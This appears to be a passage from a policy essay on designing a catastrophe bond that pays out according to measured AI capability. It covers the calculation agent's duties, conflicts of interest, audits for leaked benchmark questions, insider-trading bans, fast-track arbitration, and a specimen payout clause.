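The calculation agent should collect the test results by a fixed date, check that the testers used the right version, apply the formula and publish its calculations. If the data are defective, it should report this at once and follow the rule for missing data. It should not judge whether the result seems right or whether a disaster "really" happened, because both sides would then lobby it. Its fee should not depend on the reading, and neither the agent nor its staff should own any of the notes.

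The company that modelled the risk can also serve as the agent that determines whether a payout is due, as Parametrix does for Hannover Re's cloud bond. It already understands the contract, but the two roles can conflict. A firm that told investors there was a 1% chance of a payout might be reluctant to announce one in the first year, and it may hope that the sponsor will hire it again. A neutral body could instead choose the agent from an approved list, though that agent might know less about the payout test.

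Auditors can check things that the agent never sees, such as whether the training data contains test questions, but this exposes a developer's confidential material. Because a search may miss reworded questions, auditors should also be able to test the base model, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* did with public base models. Trout and colleagues recommend accreditation programmes for outside auditors. Their plan to price policies partly on test scores would give more developers a financial reason to distort the scores, but many contracts could then share the cost of one audit.

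Staff at the testers, the agent and the developer will know a reading before investors do. If notes trade at 95 cents on the dollar and a reading is about to make them worthless, an investor who hears a day early can sell $20 million of notes for $19 million and leave the loss to the buyer. The contract should ban insiders from trading the notes and suspend all trading between the last test result and the announcement. Investors may want a higher return because they couldn't sell during the suspension. An extra 0.25 percentage points would cost $1.25 million a year on the $500 million bond. The ban wouldn't stop an insider from betting on AI shares.

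### Arbitration with a deadline

Argentina's creditors waited nine and a half years from when Argentina refused to pay until the Court of Appeal ruled. An arbitration clause can require arbitrators the parties appointed when they signed, including at least one who understands AI testing, to decide within 60 days. The parties then have less time to gather evidence and much less chance to correct a wrong decision on appeal, and they have to pay the arbitrators to remain available. A fund that needs the money to prevent a disaster should probably accept these drawbacks for a faster decision.

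A sliding payout also makes disputes easier to handle. If the fund says the reading is 54 hours and the investors say 48, both accept that at least $250 million is due. The trustee can pay that immediately, and the arbitrators need to rule only on the remaining $62.5 million. With a step payout at 50 hours, the whole $500 million would be in dispute.

The clause should name who can start the arbitration, to avoid obstacles like the one that held up the New York claims. With a catastrophe bond, the winners would at least not be left with an unpaid judgment, because the trustee already holds the money.

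### A specimen clause

This wording is for the $500 million bond with the sliding payout. It assumes that testers can reliably measure time horizons of up to 72 hours, and its figures are illustrative. The safeguards would slow payment, because a reading could take almost five months from the start of testing, and a dispute could add another ten weeks.

1. The Trustee pays the Fund $500 million × (R − 24) / 48, less anything it has already paid, where R is the Reading in hours. It pays nothing if R is 24 or less. Total payments never exceed $500 million.
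2. Each year, the three Testers in Schedule A measure the 50% time horizon of every model in Schedule B in two rounds that start 60 days apart. For each model, the Calculation Agent takes the middle result in each round and averages the two. R is the highest of these averages.
3. The Testers follow the method, scoring rules and spending limits in Schedule C, as they stood on the date of signing. They draw secret tasks from a reserve that they sealed before that date, use each task in one round only, and replace any task that leaks.
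4. If any model solves more than 90% of the longest tasks, the Testers switch to the successor test in Schedule D from the next year. They calculate one conversion ratio from five models that have taken both tests. That ratio does not change afterwards.
5. If one Tester reports no result within 45 days of the start of a round, the Calculation Agent averages the other two. If two or more report none, it postpones the Reading and extends the bond by the same period. If a developer caused the gap by refusing access, it uses the highest result that any Tester has obtained for that developer's models.
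6. An accredited auditor may inspect the Testers' records and the training data and base models of each developer in Schedule B, all of which have agreed to this. The Calculation Agent publishes R, its working and the auditor's findings within 40 days of the last result.
7. The Calculation Agent receives a fixed fee and owns no notes. Nobody who works for it, a Tester, the auditor or a developer in Schedule B may trade the notes. All trading stops from the last result until the Calculation Agent publishes R.
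8. The Fund, or the Trustee on behalf of investors, may dispute R within 10 days of publication. The Trustee pays the undisputed amount at once. Three arbitrators, whom the parties appointed at signing, decide the rest within the next 60 days. If they miss that deadline, the published R stands.
9. Schedule E gives worked examples of the payment before a change of test, in the year of the change and in the year after. If the wording of this clause is unclear, the examples decide its meaning.
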